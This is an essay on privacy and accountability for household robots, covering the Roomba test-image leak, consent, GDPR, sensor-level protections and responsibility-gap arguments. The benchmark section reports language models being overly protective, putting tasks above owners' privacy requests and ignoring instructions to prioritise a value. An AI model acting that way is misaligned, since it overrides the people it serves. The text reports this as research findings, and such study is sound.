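Protecting one stage often isn't enough. Fan and colleagues warn that details hidden in camera images may reappear in the robot's map or its record of movements. Harmless data can also become sensitive when combined. The instruction "organize the desk" discloses nothing by itself, but together with depth images of the desk it may reveal that the owner keeps confidential financial documents there. Besides a curious cloud provider, Fan and colleagues consider insiders who can read stored logs and outsiders who see no recordings but can make inferences from when and where the robot moves.

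The example of a robot that blurs every face but still reveals Parkinson's disease is an illustration, not an experiment, but a calculation with invented numbers shows why it is plausible. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 homes with a robot include someone with the disease. The robot's log contains no pictures, but it records the robot visiting the same shelf at the same four times every day and taking a small object to the same chair. If this pattern occurs in 60% of the homes with the disease and 2% of the others, it will appear in 60 homes with the disease and 198 without it. A home with the pattern therefore has a 23% chance of including a patient, compared with 1% for all homes with a robot.

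Suppose the force sensor in the gripper also registers a hand that shakes about five times a second as it takes the bottle. If this happens in half of the homes with the disease and 1% of the others, about 30 homes with a patient and two without one show both signs, so the probability that a home with both signs has a patient rises to 94%. This assumes that the two signs are otherwise unrelated, but old age could easily cause both, so the real figure might be lower. Blurring would not have changed the result, because neither sign came from a camera. The maker also doesn't need a face to know whose home it is, because the customer's account includes an address.

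Nissenbaum describes inferring higher-order facts from lower-order data as movement up a "data food chain". Contextual integrity is hard to apply to these inferences because, unlike a diagnosis, a joint angle or a pair of coordinates means nothing on its own and has no norms governing how it is shared. Robots record such readings constantly, so it seems safer to judge a movement log by what a capable analyst could infer from it than by its column names.

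Training sets pose another problem because deleting a recording doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it, and the whole fleet may be running that model.

### Test images that reached Facebook

People label many of the recordings in training sets, and this work led to a well-known leak of images from robot vacuums. According to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022), development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 took intimate photographs inside homes in 2020. iRobot sent the images to Scale AI, a company that hires workers around the world to label data, and workers in Venezuela posted some of them in private groups on Facebook and Discord. MIT Technology Review, which broke the story in December 2022, obtained 15 of the images, including one of a woman on the toilet and one of a child.

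iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the photographs. It stressed that they came from employees and paid data collectors who had signed consent agreements, and that no customer data was involved. Its chief executive also argued that such images were necessary to train the vacuum to recognise objects.

MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that nearly a dozen participants disagreed that they had consented to this. The agreements they had signed allowed iRobot to use video and images for machine learning, but did not explicitly mention that other people would look at personal images. One tester, who had received a $30 gift card for three months of daily data, had expected people inside the company to see the pictures but had not expected the pictures to leak. iRobot told the magazine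 that it had notified the people in the 15 images. The participants who contacted the magazine had received no notice.

The pictures were posted without anyone breaking into a vacuum or a server. The testers had agreed to the filming, and the labellers had permission to open the files. Only the posting was clearly unauthorised, and encryption doesn't stop someone who is allowed to see a picture from taking a screenshot. Intrusion by an outsider is a separate problem that needs separate remedies, though one product can have both problems. *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making* (Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 ABC News report about Deebot vacuums that collected photos and audio to train AI and were also insecure. An owner may have agreed to the collection, but not to a stranger exploiting the weak security.

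Data collection has since become more ambitious. For example, Figure's partnership with the property owner Brookfield could extend it to rented homes, where one person's signature doesn't show that the landlord, the tenants and their visitors all agree.

### Who can consent

Consent carries moral weight only if people know what they are agreeing to, can refuse without serious consequences and can change their minds later. It also has to come from the right person. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told MIT Technology Review that iRobot's agreement left one tester to "unilaterally affirm the consent of every person within the home".

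A neighbour who visits may not learn about the robot until she is in the living room and it has already recorded her voice. She can ask the owner to send it away, which works if the robot also stops listening, but she may not ask because she doesn't want to seem rude. If she later asks the maker to delete the recording, she will probably have to say who she is. It would be better for the robot to assume that guests have not agreed to be recorded, and to keep nothing about them by default.

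Participants in the study by Bell and colleagues wanted complete control over data about children, and preferred a robot that requests permission each time it uses such data. That would protect children only as long as parents read the requests, and a parent who gets twenty a day will soon approve them without looking. Parents can also agree to recordings that their child will regret as an adult. iRobot's agreement encouraged data collectors to remove anything sensitive, including children, from any space where the vacuum was working. This is hard in a family home with a machine that moves around by itself.

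A care-home resident can't go elsewhere until the robot has finished, and she depends on the staff who want her to accept it. If she has dementia, she may understand the explanation in the morning and not in the afternoon. A legal representative can decide for her, but any visible fear of the robot should count too. Her agreement is hardly free if the alternative is to wait an hour for someone to lift her out of bed. The home would have to offer comparable care without the camera, and it would still need to decide what to do if a roommate objects.

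A robotaxi films people on the pavement who have had no chance to refuse. Nissenbaum argues that people in a street can normally see who is looking at them, and that a video camera takes this reciprocity away. She was replying to the defence, which is also made for robotaxis, that anyone in the street could have seen the people being filmed. If an operator searched the footage from hundreds of cars that pass the same doors every day, it could also learn when a person leaves home and which clinic she visits, which no passer-by could work out.

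An operator cannot ask every pedestrian for consent, so pedestrians have to be protected by limits on the operator, such as a ban on searching footage for particular people and a requirement to delete it quickly. This is easier to accept on Nissenbaum's account of privacy than on the control view, because for Nissenbaum consent is only one of many conditions that can make a flow of information appropriate.

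### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, including those in public places. Fan and colleagues label public settings, such as a robot navigating a park, "Not subject to the GDPR". As a general rule this is wrong, because footage from a park can contain recognisable faces. The regulation does exempt purely personal or household activities, which may cover an owner who uses her robot at home, but not the company that receives the recordings. The exemption is narrow. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Ryneš* that it did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street.

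A company that decides why and how to process personal data must have a specific purpose and state it when it collects the data. A good reason for using the data to help a robot fetch tablets doesn't automatically justify using it to train next year's model.

Each purpose also needs one of six legal bases. A contract with the owner can cover the processing needed to fetch her tablets. For neighbours and pedestrians, who have no contract, a company would most likely rely on its "legitimate interests". It would have to show that the processing is necessary for those interests, and that the interests and rights of the people recorded don't outweigh them. Using a pedestrian's picture to avoid hitting her passes this test much more easily than keeping it to improve a product.

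Health data need a further justification, such as explicit consent. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that the details customers enter when ordering medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. A log of which resident gets which tablets looks similar, so a maker would be unwise to classify it as only engineering data.

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the personal data that a stated purpose needs, so it limits what the robot may record. To find the bottle, the robot may need a sharp image of the cabinet, but it doesn't need the sound of a conversation next door. Under the GDPR, data that identify people may be kept only as long as the purpose requires, with no general limit in days. That might be a second for an image used to steer the arm and some weeks for an error report. A possible accident can be a reason to keep some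 records longer.

iRobot's agreement included a notice to testers outside the United States that their data might go to servers abroad, but no such notice to testers in the United States. Several of the US testers told MIT Technology Review that they had not known their images were going overseas.

### What people expect and what models choose

Makers could let the robot's own language model decide what to record and whom to tell. Sullivan and colleagues tested whether such models would decide as people want. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a household robot comes across private information, and recruited 450 adults in the United States. Each participant read three scenarios, rated how sensitive each one was and chose how the robot should behave, answering from the point of view of the people in the story. Each scenario received 27 sets of answers. The researchers then put the same questions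 to ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The participants wanted a lot of protection even in fairly harmless situations. At every sensitivity level above the lowest, they most often chose to have the robot switch off its sensors. They mostly accepted the robot keeping essential data for a set period, but preferred immediate deletion when the sensitivity was eight out of ten or higher. They consistently wanted the robot to share information only with the users it directly concerned.

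Six of the ten models chose the protective option in every two-way question, which matched 86.8% of the participants' answers. A program that always printed "protect" would have done equally well, so the researchers also used the macro F1 score, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. The F1 score for each answer combines how often the model was right when it chose that answer with how often it chose that answer when the participants did. For "protect" these shares are 0.868 and 1, which gives 2 × 0.868 / 1.868 = 0.93. The other answer scores zero because the models never chose it. The average of the two scores is 0.46 out of 1.

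Where the models disagreed with people on these questions, they were mostly too protective. They did worse on questions with several options, such as how long to keep data, where they matched 36% to 53% of participants' answers. Some of the mismatch was unavoidable because the 27 participants disagreed with one another, and one fixed answer per scenario cannot match them all. Showing a model how a participant had answered one other scenario improved the match on these questions by about 12 percentage points on average. But Grok 3, the best performer overall, often just repeated the example, giving identical two-way answers in about 90% of cases.

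The sample may not represent the public. Participants scored higher on a privacy-concern scale than people in earlier research, and Sullivan and colleagues suggest that mentioning robots beforehand may have influenced them. People also tend to ask for more privacy in a survey than they insist on when they have to give something up for it.

*Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) uses more than 400 simulated situations to test what a model does when privacy gets in the way of a task, which a questionnaire about recordings doesn't test. In one, a person hides a present and talks quietly about a surprise party, and the robot then receives an order to move everything elsewhere. When a task came with a privacy request, models put the task first in up to 86% of cases. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 59% accuracy in situations where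 the right action depended on changing surroundings, such as whether a meeting room was empty or in use.

More privacy is not always the right choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that privacy can hide domination and physical harm. Shen and colleagues' test cases included emergencies, such as a cry for help from a neighbouring flat, in which they considered it clearly right to alert someone. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku got such cases wrong more than 15% of the time.

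*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) found a similar tendency to give up privacy when it tested ten models that roboticists use on 8,707 computer-generated household scenes. Each scene had several reasonable actions that favoured different values. The models tended to choose safety and fitting in with people's routines, and chose privacy less often. This may not be a mistake, since the paper did not report what people would have chosen, and wiping up a slippery floor may well matter more than leaving someone alone. More worryingly, when a prompt told the models to prioritise a value that conflicted with their usual preference, they picked the wrong action 80% of the time on average. An owner therefore can't assume that a robot using such a model will put privacy first when told to.

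## What privacy protection costs in task performance

Because owners can't rely on a robot's language model to protect their privacy, engineers try to limit what the robot senses, what data it sends elsewhere and how long anyone keeps the data. Each limit can make the robot worse at its job. How much worse depends on the task and on whether developers have adapted the robot to work with the remaining data.

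### Blurring and lower resolution

The usual way to hide a face in an image is to detect it and blur it. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which spreads the detail out without destroying it. In *Privacy Blur*, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) reversed the blur of widely used image software by searching for a picture that, when blurred the same way, matched the published one. Their attacker knows the program and its settings, which some data releases disclose. Pixelation divides the image into blocks and gives each block its average colour, which is safer than blurring if the blocks are large. Two pixels with brightness 20 and 80 have an average of 50, but so do two with 40 and 60, so an attacker can't tell from the average which pair was there. Blacking out the face was safest. For most uses, training on the altered pictures reduced accuracy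 only slightly.

These methods hide only what the detector finds. The camera also takes a sharp picture first, which an intruder might copy before the software alters it. A camera that captures only 16 × 16 pixels would avoid both problems. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs*, simulated one by shrinking ordinary images. They used a network that labels each part of an image by the kind of object it shows, and scored it from 0 to 1 by how well the labelled regions overlapped with the real ones. The score fell from 0.42 on sharp images to 0.07 on tiny ones, but a system trained for tiny images reached 0.31. About two thirds of the loss therefore came from using a network that wasn't adapted to tiny images.

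A real robot then had to find a sofa, chair, table or painting. It succeeded in 34 of 40 trials with tiny images and 37 of 40 with sharp ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence on privacy is weaker, because it relies on a vision-language model that missed private information even in sharp images. Every image showed a face, a debit card, a passport or a private chat, but the model detected no readable private information in any of the 130 tiny images or in 27% of the sharp ones.

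People's privacy preferences can conflict with what a robot needs for its task. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports two online surveys, with 62 and 149 participants, in which most people accepted resolutions of 32 × 32 pixels or lower and preferred 16 × 16 or lower. They wanted lower resolution as the robot came closer to something private. A robot that only has to drive past can follow that preference, but one that has to pick up the right bottle needs the most detail at close range.

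### Depth sensors instead of cameras

A depth sensor measures the distance to surfaces and records no colour or printed text. Huang, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB*, combined sharp depth images with colour images of 16 × 12 pixels. The table gives the overlap scores as percentages.

| Input | Same dataset as in training | New dataset |
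|---|---|---|
| Sharp colour and depth | 71.2 | 50.6 |
| Depth only | 68.4 | 37.7 |
| Depth and tiny colour images | 72.2 | 41.2 |

The protection did not reduce performance on familiar data, but it made the robot's view of the room clearly worse on new data. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have missed this. Huang, Pan and Bennewitz (2026) report in *Depth-Only Open-Vocabulary 3D Semantic Segmentation For Privacy-Preserving Robotic Applications* that using depth alone also makes it harder to recognise objects from a free-form description. The depth-only system could not distinguish two brown bottles of the same shape.

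In the combined-sensor study, text-reading software recovered 331 of 384 pieces of text from the sharp colour images and none from the depth images or the tiny colour images. A model also failed to recover hair colour, eye colour or glasses from the depth or tiny colour images. The study did not test whether face shape, which can also identify someone, could be recovered. *Face in the Beam* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) matched faces scanned by a car's LiDAR, a laser depth sensor, with ordinary photographs. The program's first guess was right up to 30.5% of the time, and in the best case it did 156 times better than chance. Replacing a camera with LiDAR therefore doesn't make people anonymous, although a match requires that the photo collection include the person and that the pedestrian be close enough and facing the right way.

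### Processing on the robot

A robot that interprets its images on board need not send them to its maker or cloud provider, but it may still send maps, obstacle shapes and destinations derived from them. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (Xu and Ayday, 2026) measured what an attacker could learn from this data in simulated homes.

Researchers compared three kinds of map for robot navigation. One kept exact distances, another kept the layout but removed its absolute size and position, and the third recorded only which places connect. The robot completed all 1,000 test trips with each map. An attacker then received a strongly altered copy of a map, with some features missing and noise added to the numbers, and had to identify which of 20 homes it came from. The attacker succeeded 97% of the time with the exact map, 53% with the layout map and 78% with the connection map, compared with 5% for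 guessing. The map with the least geometric detail was not the most private. In a second set of simulated houses, the connection map was more private than the layout map, so developers have to test each format. The attacker's maps were altered copies rather than new scans, so these figures don't show how easily someone could recognise a real home.

Changing how the robot described its destination had a much clearer benefit. When the robot sent the planning software a region of the map instead of the target's name, the attacker's macro F1 score for guessing the kind of target fell from 1.000 to 0.077. The robot still succeeded in 99.5% of runs. On the medicine errand, it would send the planning software a location on the bathroom wall without mentioning medicine.

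Simplifying obstacle shapes was a worse tradeoff. It reduced the attacker's score for identifying objects from 0.704 to 0.556, but it also reduced the robot's score for predicting collisions from 1.000 to 0.950. That drop matters because an arm that moves near people has to predict collisions accurately.

### Short retention, shared updates and added noise

Deleting recordings quickly limits how much a thief or a curious employee can find. If a robot records eight hours a day, a maker that keeps footage for 30 days holds 240 hours from each household, while one that deletes it after a day holds eight. Deletion doesn't protect against someone who watches live. It also doesn't affect how well the robot does its current task, but it can make rare faults harder to diagnose later, because an engineer may need a recording of a fault that appears only once a month.

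Federated learning lets a fleet learn without pooling its recordings. Each robot trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's weights, which a server averages. These changes can still reveal the data. Take a very simple model that multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight and adds up the results. If training reduces the squared error, the change to each weight after one image is proportional to

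(prediction − correct answer) × xᵢ.

The first factor is the same for every pixel, so the list of changes is a scaled copy of the image. Large networks and averaging over many images make it harder to reconstruct an image but don't rule it out. Fan and colleagues add that heavy communication and security in changing environments are problems for federated learning.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee by adding calibrated random noise. A program M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

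Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Protection weakens with each additional report because the ε values add up. Thirty daily reports at 0.1 each give a total of 3, so one person's data can make a given set of reports up to about 20 times more likely.

If a maker uses differential privacy to publish how many homes have a robot that confuses similar bottles, a standard form of noise with ε = 0.1 puts the count off by 10 homes on average. That error hardly matters if the fault affects 200 homes, but it hides a fault that affects three. Differential privacy therefore suits statistics about common faults and makes rare ones harder to find. It also doesn't stop the maker from learning from other households that a movement pattern suggests Parkinson's disease, then looking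 for that pattern in a log it holds for one owner. It doesn't help with the robot's own view either, since noise strong enough to hide a label from an attacker would also stop the robot from reading it.

### A scheme with four privacy levels

No single protection covers the whole errand, so Fan and colleagues propose SPINE, a scheme that combines protections according to where the robot is.

| Level | Example | Sensing | Processing and storage |
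|---|---|---|---|
| L1, public | Park | Full colour and depth | Cloud models; logs keep sensor data |
| L2, internal | Office corridor | Faces and number plates masked | Partly in the cloud; stored images without identifying features |
| L3, confidential | Private office | Narrower view, irrelevant details masked | Mostly local; encrypted logs for one session |
| L4, restricted | Bathroom | Camera off if necessary, LiDAR or sparse depth instead | On the robot, in memory that it wipes after the task |

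If any stage of a task requires a higher level, the whole robot switches to it. This rule is sensible because masking the camera achieves little if the planning log still reveals the medicine.

The lowest level, L1, is the weak point because it rests on the mistaken view that the GDPR doesn't cover public places. Fan and colleagues make a milder claim in their main text, that such places typically involve no sensitive data under strict GDPR limits, but the regulation protects ordinary personal data too. This matters because L1 removes the protections for passers-by who never agreed to anything. *Face in the Beam* suggests that even depth data from a street may identify them. Fan and colleagues mention bystanders as a possible reason to raise the level. If this were a firm rule, a busy park would no longer count as L1.

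### The pixelation experiment

To estimate how much privacy protection reduces navigation performance, Fan and colleagues ran tests in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors. The task, R2R-CE, gives a robot written directions through a building, on average 32 words for a route of about ten metres. The navigation program, ETPNav, builds a map of places it has seen or could reach, compares them with the directions and picks where to go next. Fan and colleagues pixelated the program's colour images at increasing strength K, where K = 1 means no pixelation.

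They report the success rate, which is the share of runs that end within three metres of the goal, and SPL. SPL scores a failed run as zero and a successful run as the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled, so a robot that travels 20 metres when the shortest route is 10 scores 0.5. The table also shows SPL divided by the success rate, which gives the average directness of the successful runs alone.

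| K | Familiar: success | SPL | Directness | Unfamiliar: success | SPL | Directness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.600 | 0.91 | 0.510 | 0.430 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.628 | 0.541 | 0.86 | 0.587 | 0.495 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.460 | 0.340 | 0.74 | 0.360 | 0.270 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.396 | 0.257 | 0.65 | 0.377 | 0.258 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 0.392 | 0.258 | 0.66 | 0.340 | 0.237 | 0.70 |

In buildings the program had seen in training, success fell from 0.66 to 0.46 at pixelation strength 8 and to 0.39 at strength 32. Most of the drop came between strengths 4 and 8. In unfamiliar buildings, mild pixelation seemed to help, with success rising from 0.51 to 0.59 before falling to 0.36.

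That rise probably reflects a problem with the unpixelated run in unfamiliar buildings rather than a benefit of pixelation. Luck in the choice of instructions can hardly explain a rise of nearly eight percentage points, because with all 1,839 instructions in the unfamiliar test set, chance would move each success rate by only about one point. *ETPNav* (2023), the paper that introduced the program, reports 57% success and an SPL of 49% in unfamiliar buildings without pixelation, which is close to Fan and colleagues' result at strength 4 and well above their result at strength 1. In familiar buildings, their unpixelated run matches the published figures. Mild pixelation therefore probably made little difference. If the unpixelated run was faulty, strength 8 reduced success in unfamiliar buildings by about 37%, more than the 29% that Fan and colleagues report.

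### What the experiment can't settle

According to Fan and colleagues, the written directions compensate for poor images, which keeps success from collapsing. Routes become less efficient, they say, because the planner loses its visual landmarks and falls back on something like a random walk.

The experiment doesn't isolate either mechanism. ETPNav also receives depth images, which Fan and colleagues did not pixelate, and it uses depth alone to work out where it can go next. The robot could still find doorways and corridors, which may account for much of the remaining success. Testing the first explanation would require runs with blank or wrong directions and runs with degraded depth images.

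Directness fell, so the second explanation is partly right. But even under the strongest pixelation, successful routes were only about 50% longer than the shortest ones, which doesn't look like a random walk. The robot may have wandered in the runs that failed, which could be checked with a record of the planner's choices but not with either measure.

Fan and colleagues also don't report retraining ETPNav on pixelated images. In the trials with tiny images, lack of adaptation caused most of the loss in recognising objects. ETPNav's fall from 0.66 to 0.39 may therefore be due more to its lack of training on pixelated images than to a lasting effect of privacy protection.

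Nobody measured how much privacy the pixelation gained either, as Fan and colleagues partly concede. To compare the gain in privacy with the loss in task performance, the experiment would also need an attacker who tries to recognise faces or read documents at each strength. Pixelation at strength 4 might barely reduce performance but also provide almost no protection.

In the physical test, a small wheeled robot drove around a four-by-four-metre square divided into a living room, kitchen, study and bedroom. It entered the kitchen normally, had to pixelate its images or lower its camera before entering the study, and was not allowed into the bedroom. This shows that software can enforce rules for zones, but no one tested what an attacker could still learn. The example task was to move between rooms and detect falls by elderly people, and a robot that stays out of the bedroom can't detect a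 fall there. The scheme would permit a better solution, since L4 allows LiDAR or sparse depth.

### Hiding only the sensitive objects

Pixelating the whole image removes useful detail along with private detail. In *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) hide only the objects that a user names. The user writes a rule, such as that no face may be visible when a person is in view. A detector looks for the objects in each video frame, and the program blurs or blacks them out until the frame satisfies the rule.

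On driving tasks that included turning at a stop sign, a ground robot behaved identically with and without a program that hid faces, number plates and signs with road names. In tests on videos of up to 200 frames, the program concealed 97% of the sensitive objects on average. This is good evidence that strong privacy protection can have very little effect on task performance when the robot doesn't need the hidden information.

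The program also calculates a lower bound on the probability that a whole recording obeys the rule. The bound was 0.84 for the driving robot and 0.81 for one that worked in a home. A bound of 0.81 allows up to a 19% chance that something private appears somewhere in the recording. The bound shrinks as the recording gets longer, because the program multiplies the probabilities for the individual frames. If each frame is safe with probability 0.999, the bound is 0.82 after 200 frames and 0.14 after 2,000, which is about 2.4 minutes of video at 14 frames per second.

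The program reaches that speed on a graphics processor when it hides one type of object, but runs at about six frames per second on an ordinary processor. Hiding more types takes longer, and with five or more, the hidden areas also began to cover things the robot needed to see. The program offers blurring as an option, but *Privacy Blur* gives users a reason to choose the blackout instead.

In the home test, the rule was to hide all people, laptops and medication. A robot that sees only the censored images can clean the flat, but it can't fetch anyone's medication.

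### When the conflict is real

Privacy and performance conflict when the task depends on the same detail that reveals something private. The robot needs the label on the medicine bottle to take the right one, but anyone who sees the image can learn from the label what illness the owner has. There was no such conflict over the name of the destination, which the robot had exported even though the planner worked almost as well without it.

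A drop in performance after developers remove data doesn't by itself prove that privacy and performance conflict. They first have to adapt the robot to the remaining data, then test it in unfamiliar places and measure what an attacker can still learn. By this test, driving to a sofa seems to need very little private detail, while recognising arbitrary objects in a new home needs more, at least with current methods.

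Even when privacy and task performance do conflict, the conflict may be small. The robot needs a sharp image of the label only while it is at the cabinet, and it can keep that image on board and delete it after the errand. The owner could reduce the conflict further by putting a wide red band on her bottle and a wide blue one on her husband's, since the robot could tell the colours apart at a resolution too low for reading the print.

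Training is harder to reconcile with privacy. A recording of a robot's failed grasp in one home may help prevent the same failure in a thousand others, so deleting it protects one owner but may leave the others with less reliable robots. Makers can reduce this conflict by asking owners for only a few recordings of failures. They can't eliminate it, because the faults that most need studying are often rare and happen in private rooms.

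### When privacy makes a robot more reliable

Protecting privacy sometimes improves task performance too. Processing images on board keeps them private and also lets the robot keep working when its internet connection fails. Suppose a remote model completes 98% of errands while connected, and the connection works 97% of the time. The robot then completes about 95% of errands overall. A less capable onboard model that completes 96% would be both more private and more reliable.

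The advantage of deciding without remote help is larger for tasks that can't wait, such as stopping an arm before it hits a hand. It also matters when many machines need help at once. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's cars waited for confirmations that came late. A car that could decide alone would not have had to wait for one.

Onboard computers have less capacity than data centres, so the local model may do worse on unusual requests. The robot also needs the network eventually. Feng and colleagues list software updates and remote diagnostics among the cloud services that connected machines use. A robot that stays offline keeps its images at home, but it never receives the update that would stop it from confusing two brown bottles.

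## Accountability: explaining, taking blame and paying for harm

Suppose the robot brings the woman with Parkinson's disease her husband's heart medicine. She swallows two tablets and wakes up in hospital. Her family will want to know why this happened, whether anyone did something wrong and who will pay for her care. The robot's maker can meet one of these demands without meeting the others, for example by paying for her care without explaining what happened.

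### The maker and the people it answers to

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, regulator, superior or journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition also suits companies.

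In the case of the tablets, the actor is most likely the robot's maker, and the first forum is the family. The maker must have a legal, contractual or less formal duty to answer them. It has to explain its own conduct, including why it sold a robot for fetching medicine without, say, making it read the barcode, and justify that decision if it can. Saying "the robot confused two brown bottles" only describes what the machine did. The family must be able to ask follow-up questions, such as whether the same thing had happened in other homes. Someone then has to judge the answers, and it must be possible for the maker to face consequences if the judgement is unfavourable. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, along with fines and compensation, and doesn't require the forum to impose the consequences itself.

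A press release about the accident would not meet this definition, because the family can't question it. Neither would a helpline that the maker may close whenever the questions become awkward. Companies also use "accountable" as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this sense, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum calls an actor to account. A well-meaning maker may have the virtue and still leave its customers no way to call it to account.

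In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) imagine a grandmother who collapses at home while her assistance robot wanders about without calling for help. Her relatives depend on the maker's goodwill to learn what went wrong, and the maker may not have the tools or procedures to find out.

Even a determined forum may not know whom to question. The firm that trained the network, the firm that built the gripper and the firm that wrote the bottle detector can each blame the others. This is known as the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem within an organisation: it can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at its head, any of its members, or each person in proportion to their contribution. Bovens considers the last the fairest, but it requires inside knowledge that an injured customer doesn't have.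 It is more practical for her to question the company that sold her the robot and let it work out with its staff and suppliers who contributed what.

### Cause, blame, liability and records

Causing a harm doesn't by itself create a duty to answer for it. The robot gripped the wrong bottle, and the pharmacist contributed by using two similar ones, but neither fact determines who owes the family an explanation. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats the example of a bus passenger who leaves an empty seat between two strangers who later marry. The passenger helped to bring about the marriage, but nobody can call her to account for it.

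Blaming someone means judging that they did wrong without a good excuse. A maker can owe an explanation even if it is blameless, and often only the explanation shows whether it is to blame. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. It can exist without blame, and an insurer can pay a victim's family without anyone explaining what happened.

Transparency means outsiders can see how a system or a company works, and traceability means someone can reconstruct a particular event from records. Both help a forum ask good questions, but neither gives it a right to answers. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about software agents, programs that edit code, fill in web forms or change bookings on someone's behalf. Of these, 37 clearly described records for monitoring what an agent does. Only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong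 action, and only one clearly described how an affected person could challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and companies may have procedures they don't publish, so the counts don't show how common such procedures are. A robot maker could easily do the same, though, by keeping detailed sensor logs without giving people a way to complain.

### The responsibility-gap argument

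Some philosophers think that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody to blame, even if the forum does its job well. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how we usually assign responsibility. If someone uses a candle properly and burns her house down, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. The user has control over the candle because she knows how it normally behaves, but nobody can give her that knowledge about a machine that learns.

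In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar case about weapons that choose their own targets. In one example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and there seems to be nobody who could fairly be tried for the crime. Matthias and Sparrow share an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
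2. Nobody has enough control over, or foresight of, some of the behaviour that machines learn.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. So there are some harms for which it is fair to blame no one.

The first premise fits ordinary practice. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive and a sandstorm blocks the view, so hardly anyone would blame the technician when the vehicle falls into a hole.

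To support the second, Matthias describes a robot dog, a more advanced version of Sony's AIBO, that adjusts its gait as it learns. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops through the flat and injures a child. Its programmers never wrote a rule about galloping, and the child's parents only switched the dog on. Sparrow argues that holding programmers responsible for what an autonomous weapon does would be like holding parents responsible for children who have left home. Sparrow also argues that the officer who sends the weapon into battle can't fairly answer for targets that the machine chose for itself.

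Sparrow supports the third premise by arguing that blaming something makes sense only if punishing it would, and that punishment requires suffering that other people would take seriously. An army could switch off or destroy a robot, but that would not punish a machine that can't suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias doubts that people will give up learning machines and calls for new moral and legal practices to deal with the gap.

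### Objections to the premises

The mistake with the tablets is foreseeable. Researchers reported in 2025 that a robot had gone for a look-alike instead of its owner's belongings, so a maker in 2026 should know that its robot could confuse two brown bottles. If one task in a million ends in such a mix-up, a maker whose robots do 7.3 million tasks a year can expect about seven a year. It can't predict in which homes they will happen, but it knows enough to add a barcode check or exclude medicine from the robot's tasks.

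Matthias anticipated this reply and rejected it, because a statistic about a type of machine doesn't guarantee that a particular one won't make a mistake. That is true, but blame doesn't normally require such precise foresight. A landlord who ignores a gas leak is to blame for the explosion even if nobody could have predicted the day.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, also challenges the premise about control. Its example is a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car at that moment, but she knew the risk and chose to drive, so many people would hold her responsible. On this view, anyone who knowingly chooses to use an autonomous machine accepts responsibility for the kinds of accident it can foreseeably cause.

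The comparison shows that losing control is not always an excuse, but it doesn't show that deploying a machine always deserves blame. The driver could perhaps have taken a bus. Suppose instead that a maker tests its robot thoroughly and adds the barcode check, and the robot then confuses medicines less often than human carers do. A smudged barcode may still lead to an injury one day, but selling the robot was reasonable, so it is hard to say what the maker did wrong. Even so, the maker may owe the family an explanation and compensation.

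The chapter treats the user as the most obvious person to blame, and its examples include the occupant of a self-driving car. This is also doubtful, because a robotaxi passenger knows far less about the software's weaknesses than the company does and can't fix them.

Responsibility is harder to assign for new kinds of behaviour, such as the dog's galloping. According to the chapter, there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. How often this happens depends partly on how the robot learns. Matthias's dog keeps learning in its owner's flat, where its maker can't observe it. A maker that trains the network centrally and sends out finished versions can test the same software that will run in people's homes.

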